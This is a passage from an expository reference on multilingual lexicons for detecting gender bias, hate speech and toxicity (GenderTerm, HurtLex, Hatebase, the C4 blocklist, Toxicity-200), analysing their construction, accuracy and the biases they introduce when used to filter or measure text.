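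Whether even "chairman" is exclusionary depends on context. Doughman and Khreich define a term as exclusionary when it refers to someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. "The committee will elect a chairman" fits this definition, while "the chairman, David Lee, resigned" may simply be accurate, but a term list flags both. It would be much more precise on job advertisements and regulations, which describe people not yet chosen, than on news reports. Counts of gendered words avoid this difficulty because they measure only whom a text mentions. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses such counts, with 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms.

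### GenderTerm

UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, publishes and maintains *GenderTerm*, a searchable lexicon of about 650 entries in Arabic, English, French, Russian and Spanish. It calls the lexicon a "live document", invites questions and suggestions from users, and promises to update the accompanying resources as usage evolves. It does not say who decides on changes or how often it reviews the entries.

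UN Women's GenderTerm is a different sort of list from Doughman and Khreich's, despite the similar name. Each entry gives an English term and its recommended translations, and many of the terms are ordinary vocabulary in UN work, such as "legal pluralism", "liaison office" and "maternal mortality". Software that flagged every match would therefore flag correct wording in a report on maternal health. GenderTerm helps translators choose wording, but a detection list would also need the terms to avoid.

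The entries show that inclusive wording carries over unevenly between languages. For "marginalized", Spanish has both *marginalizada* and *marginalizado*, with the feminine first, while French has only the masculine *marginalisé*. "Legal service providers" is translated with both masculine and feminine forms in Spanish, a masculine plural in French, and "legal organisations providing services" in Russian, which avoids naming people. "Manosphere", a recent word for online communities hostile to feminism, has an English entry but no translation yet in the other four languages.

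### One job title in three languages

Suppose an employer wants an experienced engineer of either sex. English, Spanish and Turkish give a list very different things to match.

| | English | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | We are looking for an experienced engineer | Buscamos un ingeniero experimentado | Deneyimli bir mühendis arıyoruz |
| A woman in the job | engineer | ingeniera | mühendis |
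| A mixed group | engineers | ingenieros | mühendisler |
| Words marked as masculine in the advertisement | none | un, ingeniero, experimentado | none |

An English list doesn't need an entry for "engineer", only a pattern to catch a later "he" that refers to the engineer. A Turkish list doesn't need that pattern, because the pronoun *o* means both "he" and "she". It would instead include compounds such as *bilim adamı* ("scientist", literally "science man"), which has the neutral alternative *bilim insanı* ("science person").

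In Spanish, the masculine form is the traditional default for a person of unknown gender and for a mixed group, so adding *ingeniero* to a list would flag nearly every conventional advertisement for engineers. It would also flag *el ingeniero Juan Pérez*, where the masculine is correct, and *las ingenieras y los ingenieros*, which includes both forms. A useful list has to store *ingeniero* and *ingeniera* as a pair, along with rules about the surrounding words. Lemmatizing the text can make matters worse, because a lemmatizer that turns *ingeniera* into *ingeniero* removes the difference the list is meant to detect.

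Different problems need different rules. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tests for language models in Italian, includes the generic masculine, as in *il candidato* for any candidate, and the mismatched masculine, as in *il professore ordinario Maria Rossi*. To find the mismatch, a program has to identify Maria as a woman's name, because the word *professore* is not wrong in itself.

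A German term list also has to handle new inclusive spellings. *Building Bridges* (2024) gives four forms of "consultant", each with its plural: masculine *Berater*, feminine *Beraterin*, neutral *Beratende* and inclusive *Berater\*in*. Other writers use a colon or an underscore instead of the star. A program that splits words at punctuation reduces *Berater\*in* to *Berater* and *in*, and so flags the inclusive form as masculine. The choice of form may also matter to readers. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) found that, on the recruitment site StepStone, the link between inclusive job titles and views by women depended on which form the title used.

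A program also can't simply count masculine and feminine endings, because a noun's grammatical gender may differ from the person's. Spanish *persona* (person) and *víctima* (victim) are feminine even when they refer to men. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language Corpora* (2024) used a language model to find the words for people in Spanish texts and counted them by grammatical gender. Of the words that can refer to anyone, it counted 258 as feminine and 92 as masculine, and 183 of the 258 were *persona* or its plural. The job board's staff used *persona* to make advertisements neutral, changing "if you are dynamic" from *si eres dinámico* to *si eres una persona dinámica*, but a count of endings would record that edit as a change from masculine to feminine.

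When Del Carpio and Fujiwara counted gendered words in the unedited advertisements, they left out four words that the staff rarely changed, including *usuario* (user) and *nuestro* (our), whose ending depends on the thing owned, not the owner. They found an average of 2.85 gendered words per advertisement. Including the four words would have raised the average to 4.4. The same count in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, would be close to zero whatever employers think about hiring women.

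## HurtLex: one Italian list translated into more than fifty languages

A language without its own list can get one by translation. HurtLex began as about a thousand Italian words and now has lists for more than fifty languages. Software translated the words, and people decided only which meanings to carry over, whereas people translated the *No Language Left Behind* lists themselves.

### De Mauro's inventory

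In May 2016 the lower house of the Italian parliament set up a committee on intolerance, xenophobia, racism and hate, later named after Jo Cox, a British MP who was murdered the following month. One of its experts, the linguist Tullio De Mauro, compiled an inventory of *parole per ferire* ("words to hurt"), a phrase from a nursery rhyme by Gianni Rodari. He wanted to record and classify the hateful words circulating in Italy, as a first step towards further analysis, and he warned that parts of the inventory were repugnant. It appears in the Camera dei deputati's *Relazione finale* (2017), which the committee approved six months after De Mauro's death.

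Besides slurs, De Mauro's inventory includes words that carry a stereotype and neutral words that people turn into insults, such as the names of animals and plants. *Hurtlex* (Bassignana, Basile and Patti, 2018) turned the inventory into a file that software can use, and gives the share of each of its 17 categories.

| Group | Categories | Share of the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotypes | Ethnic slurs; places and their inhabitants; occupations; physical disability; cognitive disability; moral and behavioural defects; social and economic disadvantage | 28.7% |
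| Hate words beyond stereotypes | Plants; animals; male genitals; female genitals; prostitution; homosexuality | 29.1% |
| Other insults | General derogatory words; words with possible negative connotations; crime and immoral behaviour; the seven deadly sins | 42.2% |

Ethnic slurs make up only 3.9% of the inventory, while general derogatory words make up 26.7%. No category covers religious groups, and the one for deadly sins covers conduct such as sloth. Many matches on a HurtLex word therefore indicate rudeness, and only some indicate bias by gender, race or religion.

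### From words to meanings to other languages

Bassignana and colleagues extracted 1,138 items from the inventory. They removed ten words that belong to idioms, such as "crocodile" from "crocodile tears", and duplicates of words that De Mauro had put in several categories, leaving 1,072 lemmas. They took the part of speech for 59% of these from MultiWordNet, a database that links Italian words to English ones with the same meaning, and added the rest by hand.

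Next they looked up each lemma in BabelNet, a multilingual network in which each node holds the words for one meaning in different languages. BabelNet had a definition for 71% of the lemmas, but it returns every meaning of a word. *Finocchio*, for example, is the Italian for fennel, an insult for a gay man and the name of a Rome metro station. Translating all three meanings would add irrelevant terms to the list of hate words, so people had to judge the meanings before the software translated them.

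Two experts labelled a trial set of 200 meanings as offensive, neutral or not offensive, and agreed on 87.6%. For *finocchio*, the insult was offensive, the vegetable neutral and the station of that name not offensive. The team then split the neutral label into one for meanings that become insults through metaphor and one for meanings that are negative without being insults, such as the main senses of "criminal". With four labels, two other experts agreed on 61%. Of their disagreements, 43% were about whether a meaning was a possible metaphorical insult or not offensive at all. That choice decides whether the meaning stays in the lexicon, so the experts disagreed about keeping at least one meaning in six.

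The team discarded the meanings labelled "not offensive" and retrieved words for the remaining meanings from BabelNet in every language it supported. HurtLex sorts the results into two levels. The conservative level has translations of offensive meanings only, such as foreign words for the insulting sense of *finocchio*. The inclusive level adds translations of the other meanings that the team kept. One inclusive entry, in the plants category, is the Bulgarian word *tikva*, which usually means "pumpkin" but can also be a rude word for someone's head. A search that uses the inclusive level will therefore also match harmless text, such as recipes.

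### Why the English list is longer than the Italian one

The *HurtLex* repository has lists under 53 headings, from Afrikaans to Chinese, but one heading is Simple English, the name of a Wikipedia edition in basic vocabulary, so the lists cover 52 languages. The repository's main page doesn't give the length of each list, but studies that used the lists do. *Cross-lingual Capsule Network for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2021) drew 6,287 English, 4,286 Italian and 3,565 Spanish entries from HurtLex.

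The English list is 47% longer than the Italian one, even though every meaning in it came from an Italian word, because BabelNet holds more English words for the same meanings. This is partly because WordNet, the database that such networks build on, began as a description of English. The difference in length is therefore not evidence that English speakers have more insults. The Italian list has also grown, to four times the length of De Mauro's inventory, presumably because BabelNet returned Italian synonyms too.

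The same 2021 study used a second multilingual resource, a list of words with negative sentiment. It supplied almost equal numbers of words for the three languages: 2,955 for English, 2,893 for Italian and 2,720 for Spanish. This suggests that the gap between the HurtLex lists may not reflect how much hostile vocabulary each language has. HurtLex also has lists for Welsh, Maltese and Swahili. BabelNet probably has fewer words in those languages, and if so, their lists will be shorter regardless of how much abuse people write in them.

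### What native speakers kept

A list's length is also a poor guide to how many of its entries are usable. Native speakers have reviewed at least two of the translated lists. *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words* (Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues, 2022) covers the Greek list, and *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian* (Osenova, 2024) covers the Bulgarian one.

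| Language | Entries | Kept | Test for keeping a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3,114 | 737 (24%) | All four annotators find it offensive, always or in some contexts |
| Bulgarian | 2,865 | 817 (29%), with others still under review | The word is clearly offensive |

The Greek test is strict, because requiring four people to agree removes many words that one person would accept. The annotators were also a narrow group, all women studying linguistics and none from a marginalised community. They agreed more closely after several rounds of discussion about what counts as offensive, so the final list represents one shared view.

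Many of the Greek errors were mechanical. The list contained 384 English or French words, 298 extra inflected forms of words already present, and about 194 meaningless phrases, including the Greek for "pudding" followed by the Greek for "head". "Pudding-head" is an old English word for a fool, so the software had evidently translated the compound piece by piece. The Bulgarian list included "apple parquet", "tomahawk business" and "with the exception of". The meaningless phrases do little harm in practice because hardly anyone writes them, but they inflate the number of entries.

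Ordinary words that offend only in Italian cause more trouble, because they match harmless text. The Greek list included "mozzarella", probably because the word can describe a spineless person in Italian, but the Greek reviewers all considered it harmless. Osenova likewise rejected "entrepreneur", "porter", "changing clothes" and "normal". She also found words that offend only when used ironically, such as "smart" in "You are very smart!", a use that no list can distinguish from a compliment.

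The opposite failure occurs when a language has the insult but its dictionary database doesn't record it. Osenova compared the Bulgarian entries with a Bulgarian wordnet and found that 729 of 1,370 were missing, either as words or in the relevant meaning. The wordnet defined "swine" as a farm animal and "worm" as an animal and a computer virus, but not as insults. If BabelNet has the same gaps, translating the offensive meaning will not produce these words. They can enter HurtLex only through the animal meaning, at the inclusive level, which also admits words that are not insults.

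Some insults have no equivalent in other languages. HurtLex includes an Italian insult for people from the south of Italy, but most languages have no word for southern Italians, let alone a contemptuous one. An accurate translation would be a description that nobody uses as an insult. Translation also misses insults that have no counterpart in the Italian list, which dates from 2016, such as the English "karen". Bassignana and colleagues acknowledged that hate speech follows regional and cultural patterns.

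Reviewers can't tell how many native insults are missing, because they see only what the translation produced. Osenova partly addressed this by adding synonyms from the Bulgarian wordnet. Stamou and colleagues instead reorganised the Greek words, replacing the category of deadly sins with one for religion and adding one for Greek history, which includes the name of armed bands from the Ottoman period. Neither study measured how much abusive text its corrected list would catch.

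HurtLex's maintainers invite native speakers to submit corrections and ask them to number the first manually revised list in each language 2.0. The repository's table of languages shows only versions 1.0 to 1.2 for all 53 headings, so anyone who downloads a list from it will get an uncorrected one. The Greek study appears separately in the repository, along with a revised Italian list that gives each word an offensiveness score calculated from many people's ratings. Researchers still use HurtLex, and in 2026 Franzese and colleagues pooled it with eight other sources to find candidates for a new lexicon.

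### What a match shows in Italian

Even in Italian, where translation errors matter least, a match can be weak evidence of hate. Bassignana and colleagues searched 6,008 tweets that other researchers had collected using keywords about immigration and ethnic minorities. About 45% of the tweets contained a word from the crime category, and 7% contained one from the category of ethnic slurs. But the words for "terrorism", "thief" and "steal" became much rarer as tweets became more hateful, aggressive or offensive. Such words often appear in discussions of crime, so a program that treated each match as a sign of hate would perform badly on these tweets.

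HurtLex did better as one input to a trained classifier. In a 2018 competition to identify misogynous tweets, a team from the University of Turin, where HurtLex originated, told its classifier which HurtLex categories appeared in each tweet. The team came first in both English and Spanish. The most useful categories were prostitution, male and female genitals, and disability. The classifier could learn from labelled tweets which categories mattered, while a program that only matches words has to treat them all alike.

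### HONEST: counting hurtful completions

HurtLex has also become a measuring instrument for language models. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "The woman dreams of being a ___" and counted how often the completion contained a HurtLex word. They combined 28 identity terms, 14 male and 14 female, with 15 sentence patterns, which gives 420 sentences per language. The languages were English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish, and native speakers checked the sentences in the last five. The score is a simple proportion:

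HONEST = completions containing a HurtLex word / (number of sentences × K)

K is the number of completions the model gives for each sentence. With K = 20 there are 8,400 completions, so one English model's score of 3.55% means that about 298 of them were hurtful.

The models date from 2018 to 2020, so their results are now historical. Most belonged to the BERT family, which fills in a missing word, and four were versions of GPT-2, which continues a text. Across all the models, 4.3% of completions were hurtful. With K = 1, a French model's first choice was hurtful for 78 of the 420 sentences, about sixteen times as many as the 5 for an English model. With K = 20, the French model scored 7.07%, about twice the English model's 3.55%. GPT-2 scored higher than BERT partly because it could produce several words per completion, any of which might be on the list.

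The models completed sentences about women and men with different insults. In English, 5.5% of BERT completions about women contained a word from the prostitution category, compared with 1.1% of those about men, and the rate was higher for women in all six languages. Nozza and colleagues also report that completions about men referred to homosexuality more often, on average in 4% of cases compared with about 1% for women. That average depends heavily on Italian and French. In English, the rates for both BERT and GPT-2 were slightly higher for women. HONEST also counts "he is gay" as hurtful, although "gay" is an identity term. Nozza and colleagues concede that such sentences aren't necessarily hurtful, but argue that a model shouldn't offer them as its first completion.

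HONEST misses some insults to women because the Italian list has *buffone* (clown) and *cretino* (moron) but not the feminine *buffona* and *cretina*. General derogatory words appeared in 12.3% of completions about men and 9.2% of those about women, a difference Nozza and colleagues attribute to the missing forms. But English BERT models showed a similar gap, at 6.4% for men and 2.8% for women, even though English insults rarely have feminine forms, so the missing forms can explain only part of the difference.

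Comparisons between languages are harder to defend. Nozza and colleagues found the highest scores in French and suggested that training data or swearing habits might explain the differences. The lists could also explain them, because each language's score depends on which words BabelNet supplied and how many of those words are offensive. Greek reviewers rejected three in four words on the Greek list, and a Greek version that used the uncorrected list would still count them.

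Researchers have nevertheless extended the method from women and men to LGBTQAI+ people, though the *HONEST* code page covers this group only in English. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, still includes HONEST among the datasets for testing models, but warns that it can miss hurtful expressions that are not in the lexicon. A model can also score zero and still produce stereotypes that sound like praise, such as the idea that women are good at cooking. Nozza and colleagues left these stereotypes for later work.

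## Hatebase and the C4 blocklist: two public lists and what matching without context does

HurtLex spread to other languages through translation software. Hatebase depended on volunteers who sent in words they knew and reported where people used them. Srba and colleagues called it the most popular lexicon for hate speech detection in 2021.

Timothy Quinn founded Hatebase, which launched in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities threatened by mass atrocities. They hoped that a record of hate speech would give early warning of violence and help aid organisations decide where to send staff and money. Global Voices' *Say What?! Website Collects Hate Speech for Genocide Prevention* (2013) lists four questions contributors had to consider before adding a term: whether it refers to a specific group, whether people can use it maliciously, whether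 independent sources confirm it, and whether finding it in a random tweet would mean anything.

Contributors could also report a "sighting", a use of a term at a known time and place. Hatebase's *What does it mean to have "overheard" hate speech* advised them to count a slur heard on live radio but not one heard in a film. *hate speech detect*, code for downloading the English vocabulary, shows that an entry gave the term, its meaning, an offensiveness rating and the number of sightings. Contributors also recorded the kind of group targeted, such as an ethnicity or gender, and could cite a source. The project's coordinator, Raashi Saxena, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that the ratings were useful because some terms are offensive only to one community or in one part of the world.

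Sightings grew from 60,000 in December 2013 to about a million by 2022, helped by software that searched Twitter for listed terms. The Sentinel Project's *Meet hatebrain the automated social media monitoring engine* (2013) explains how the software handled context. It discarded a tweet if the term followed "define", "spell" or "the phrase". It accepted some terms if the tweet came from a particular country, such as "bogan" (an uncouth person) in Australia. For the rest, it looked for nearby clues such as "idiot", "go back" or "you're a", and checked how often moderators had accepted the same term before. These rules settled 37% of the tweets that the software could locate, and human moderators had to judge the others.

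Hatebase's sighting totals include friendly and reclaimed uses of a term. If one Irish person jokingly called another a "bog trotter", for example, Hatebase counted it, on the grounds that it showed the community tolerated the word.

### Four terms per language

The Sentinel Project reported in *Hate in every language we need your help* (2018) that Hatebase's vocabulary had more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages. Over 60% were English and about 8% were Spanish, which left roughly 350 terms for the other 88 languages, an average of about four each. The Sentinel Project explained that English was its working language, and asked native speakers of other languages to volunteer for as little as an hour.

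Three years later, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SWSR*, found that Hatebase had few terms they could use for Chinese. They were building a dataset of sexist comments from the social network Weibo and an accompanying lexicon, SexHateLex. They took 29 terms from Hatebase (the paper also gives the figure as 39), 599 from Wikipedia, 1,014 from a collection of profane sentences and 1,240 from a list of sexual words. Merging the four sources left 2,109 terms. The team then added common misspellings and the five most similar words for each term, and removed errors and duplicates. The final list had 3,016 terms, about 1% of them from Hatebase.

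SexHateLex is long enough, but many of its entries are weak evidence of sexism. The entries that occur most often in the Weibo comments include the Chinese words for "curse", "die" and "discrimination", which people also use when complaining about sexism. Jiang and colleagues tested eight classifiers with and without the lexicon. Average F1 rose for four of them, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The best score was 0.776 without the lexicon and 0.780 with it, a difference too small to mean much on a test set of about 900 comments.

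### The end of Hatebase

Hatebase closed in 2022 so its team could concentrate on other projects. It deleted its user data and deprecated the interface that programs used to download terms, but left the website up as a browsable archive. The closure seems to have come quickly, since Saxena mentioned plans to expand the software in an interview that same year. She also said that the team was very small and that getting contributions from more regions and languages was a huge challenge.

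Hatebase's *What other hate speech data sources are available?* refers former users to other collections. One large alternative, Weaponized Words, covers more than 137 languages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used it but couldn't publish the entries under its terms of service, so readers can't check the search terms. Other researchers have made smaller lists with local help. For *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023), 13 paid annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya supplied terms, and annotators from the same country checked each other's work.

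### What people saw in the matched tweets

The best-known test of Hatebase's vocabulary is *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017). The researchers searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, found 33,458 users who had written them, and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet. The researchers gave them a definition of hate speech and told them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets.

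| Label | Majority chose it | All chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive but not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

On this sample, the list had a precision of about 5% if only hate speech counts as a correct match, and about 81% if offensive language counts too. The study can't measure the list's recall, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term.

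The 5% probably understates how accurate the list would be as a lexicon of gender bias. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the workers tended to label racist and homophobic words as hate speech but words that demean women as only offensive, so some of the 76% would count as biased language under the definition that opens this reference. Other tweets in that group quoted rap lyrics or used strong language among friends.

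The tweets labelled "neither" included harmless uses of "charlie" and "bird", which were both on the list. "Bird" is British slang for a woman, but most tweets with the word are about birds. Hatebase should have excluded both words based on its own question about finding a term in a random tweet.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labelled tweets. Its precision for hate speech was 0.44, about nine times the list's, and it found 61% of the hateful tweets. These figures may overstate its performance, because the paper describes training the final model on the whole dataset and then labelling the same tweets with it. The researchers recommended a shorter, more precise list for anyone who still needed one, and released a cut-down version of the Hatebase list.

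### From image search to C4

Shutterstock, a stock image company, originally made the second list to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions, not to detect hate speech. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answers were subjective and invited the public to add words, particularly in languages other than English.

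Leaving "sex" out of a search box's suggestions does little harm. But researchers at Google later used the English list to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of web pages for training language models, including Google's T5. They started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dropped every page that contained any listed word. The rule applied equally to a pornographic page and a health leaflet that used the word "sex" once, and no later step checked the word's meaning.

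Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this step.

| | Pages | Tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Removed | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. This must be partly because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and these words were scattered at random, the filter would remove 4% of 400-word pages but 33% of 4,000-word pages. Whole-page removal therefore discards long documents, such as court judgments and medical articles, more often than short ones, even when they use listed words at no higher a rate.

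Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages the filter had removed and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics.

### Who lost most from the filter

Dodge and colleagues next asked whether the blocklist removed some people's writing more than others'. They used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. It estimates how closely a text resembles the English of tweets from areas with many Black, Hispanic or White residents. They gave each page the label with the highest probability.

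| Variety of English | Share of pages removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. One likely cause is that some listed words are ordinary or friendly in one community and offensive in another. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

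The blocklist does not explain most of the scarcity, though. Based on a calculation from the table, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus even without the blocklist. The rest of the gap must come from the web itself, C4's other filters or the model, which was trained on tweets and may misclassify web pages. The labels describe a style of writing and don't identify the author's race.

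For mentions of groups, Dodge and colleagues counted 22 identity terms and used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log [share of pages with the term that the filter removed / share of all pages that the filter removed]

A positive value means that the filter removed pages with the term more often than average. Terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. This is partly the intended result, since pornographic sites use several of these words as labels. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including several about marriage or dating. The sample is small, but if its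 proportions are roughly right, the filter removed many harmless pages about gay people.

They argued that models trained on such a corpus will work less well on text by and about minorities, and advised against using blocklists to build training sets. The argument is plausible, but they did not train models on both versions of C4 to test it. Later research has found a similar loss of text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods described in them. The filters reduced harmful content, but also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

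### Length across languages

Shutterstock's list has versions for 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. The English version has 403 words, according to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), which compared it with a list of 958 words that supposedly came from Google. Together the two lists contain 965 different words, so all but seven of Shutterstock's words are also on the longer list.

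Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained. A successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, merges it with many other profanity lists from the web and covers 75 languages. Its term counts differ greatly from those of another multilingual collection, which *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) used in a competition on rewriting toxic text.

| Language | *LDNOOBW V2* | Competition lexicon |
|---|---|---|
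| Russian | 9,569 | 140,517 |
| Hindi | 1,102 | 133 |
| Japanese | 783 | 328 |
| German | 685 | 247 |
| Amharic | 71 | 245 |

Russian has 14 times as many entries as German in the first list and 569 times as many in the second. Hindi has many more entries than Amharic in one list and fewer in the other. As with HurtLex, the number of entries for a language doesn't measure the size of its abusive vocabulary.

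The notes to *LDNOOBW V2* explain some of its numbers. English has 12,996 entries, partly because the file includes many spellings invented to get past filters. Polish has 12,639 because its file lists different grammatical forms. The other files omit any word already in the English one, so a borrowed English swear word does not add to the Dutch or German total. Azerbaijani has 37 entries and Klingon has 33. A filter that used these lists to drop pages would be much stricter on English than on Azerbaijani, which would make the Azerbaijani pages look cleaner.

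### Why developers still filter by word

Matching words takes little computation, which matters a great deal for a corpus of hundreds of millions of pages. Anyone who applies the same list and matching rules to the same text will also get the same result. Dodge and colleagues could identify the pages missing from C4 because the list and the scripts for building the corpus were public. If Google had used an unpublished classifier with the same faults, outsiders would have struggled to discover them.

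Most of the damage comes from deleting a page because of a single match. Some developers still do this. The training data for *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, excluded every document that contained a word such as *idioot* (idiot). In the documentation, Fietje's developer acknowledges that the list includes ambiguous words, such as *zak*, which can be an insult or just mean "bag". The developer accepted the losses because Fietje was built on an existing model and needed high-quality text more than a complete sample of Dutch. For future versions, the developer proposes automatic classifiers and other measures.

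A list can also be used to record matches without removing the page. The notes to *LDNOOBW V2* recommend treating matches as one sign of quality among several, as the developers of the RedPajama training corpus do. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports online moderators, suggests that applications can use such lists to flag content for human review, and warns of unintended consequences in any language. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identifies adult pages by web address instead of by words, using a list of about 3.7 million addresses that its maintainer updates two or three times a week. A health leaflet on a hospital's website would pass this check whatever words it contained, but a single address can cover a large site with mixed content.

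By October 2025, researchers were also using word lists to examine training data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* describes a search index for the training text of Apertus, an open language model. The researchers searched it for entries from Shutterstock's list and Weaponized Words to see where potentially harmful text occurred. Word filters still exist, however, and the 2026 audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues included two.

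## Toxicity-200: lists commissioned from translators for 200 languages

Hatebase relied on volunteers and collected an average of about four terms per language, excluding English and Spanish. In 2022 Meta's translation project, *No Language Left Behind*, paid professional translators to compile a word list in each of 200 languages and released the lists together as Toxicity-200.

The lists were meant to catch added toxicity, a translation error in which an offensive word appears in the translation but not in the original. For example, the researchers' model translated a Quechua sentence about treating symptoms as "It's a pain in the ass." A good translation keeps any offensive words in the original, so the researchers warned against assuming that the lists suit content moderation.

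The entries are mainly common profanities, insults and hate speech terms, along with pornographic terms, words used to bully people, and names of body parts associated with sex. As with HurtLex, a match therefore often shows rudeness rather than bias.

### The translators' template

The researchers first drew up a list in English, mostly American English. They then gave translators a template with each word's category, part of speech and register (slang, vulgar or formal), and a pointer to the dictionary definition of its offensive sense. A translator using these notes would know to translate "snowflake" as an insult rather than a weather term.

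In the template, translators were advised to replace any word that also had a harmless sense with a less ambiguous phrase, usually of no more than three words. By that principle, "generation snowflake" would be a safer entry than "snowflake", though it would miss the insult when someone uses "snowflake" alone.

The template had room for inflected forms, and translators were to include the common ones and leave out rare or archaic ones. The researchers accepted disguised spellings such as "1diot" but didn't ask for them.

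The template also had a section for local terms with no direct English equivalent, each with an explanation. Translators could add around forty, with as many forms of each as they needed. This limit was a compromise, because the researchers found that unrestricted additions brought in noise. The word lists in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to extract the most frequent toxic words from texts in nine languages, give an idea of what belongs in this section. The German words included *Lügenpresse* ("lying press") and *Asylanten*, an often disparaging word for asylum seekers, while Hindi and Amharic speakers made more use of animal names. Translating an American list word for word would probably miss the two German terms.

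Some translators felt obliged to translate every entry, even when their language had no such insult. In response, the researchers asked them to decide first whether an equivalent existed, and added a one-hour training session. A second translator could review the list. Low-resource languages had few available translators, so one person's outlook could shape a whole list. Writing down offensive words may be riskier in some countries than in others, and translators were free to refuse the work.

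### Inflection and missing words

The lists average 271 entries, but the median is 143. The shortest has 36 entries. The longest has 6,078, about a ninth of all entries in the collection.

Inflection explains much of the length of the longest lists. The Czech list has 2,534 entries and the Polish list 2,004. The Czech adjective *hloupý* (stupid) has 11 different forms for gender, number and case, not counting the comparative and superlative, while English "stupid" has one. If every Czech entry were an adjective listed in all 11 forms, the list would cover about 230 words. The detector compares text directly with the entries, without reducing words to their dictionary forms, so the Czech list has to include every form and needs far more entries than an English list to cover the same words.

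Differences in inflection can't explain a list of only 36 entries. When Costa-jussà and colleagues checked one collection of recorded speech against the English list, they found 110 different entries. Some were forms of the same word, but a language with no inflection and an equivalent for most of the English words should still have well over 36 entries. Either the language lacks many of these insults, or the translator didn't know them, overlooked them or preferred not to write them down. The number of entries isn't enough to tell which. A better comparison would reduce each list to lemmas and count how many of the English meanings have at least one translation.

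### What unequal recall does to a comparison

Suppose 2% of sentences are toxic in each of two languages, and one language's list has a recall of 60% while the other's has 20%. With no false alarms, the first list flags 1.2% of sentences and the second 0.4%. Someone who trusted these figures would conclude that the first language had three times as much toxic text.

False alarms add to both figures. If the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sentences that a list flags, then:

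measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.5% for the first list and 2% for the second, perhaps because the second includes a few everyday words. The measured rates become 1.69% and 2.36%, so the second language now looks worse even though nothing about the speakers has changed.

*No Language Left Behind* provides real values for the formula. The researchers used their model to translate English comments, which people had already labelled (13.8% as toxic), into the other languages. The detector, later named ETOX, flagged any comment with at least one listed term. The last column below applies the formula to text in which 2% of sentences are toxic.

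| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Measured rate when 2% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.4% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| French | 63.6% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Average of languages the model translates fairly well | 22.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

In every row, false alarms make up more than four-fifths of the measured rate. The average recall of 22.8% is probably an underestimate, because machine translation may soften or lose an insult, and the test would count that as a miss. The researchers suggest that poor word splitting accounts for some of the lowest scores, such as those for Hindi, Kannada and Telugu.

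If both error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This gives 2% for both invented languages, as it should. But when recall is low, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. Estimating the second list's rate at 2.2% instead of 2% would lower the corrected figure from 2% to 0.9%, while the same error would lower the first language's figure only to 1.7%. Estimating recall also takes a lot of reading. Only about one in 61 unflagged sentences in the second language is toxic, so a person would have to read thousands to find enough toxic ones. A team with that much labelled text in every language would have less need for a list.

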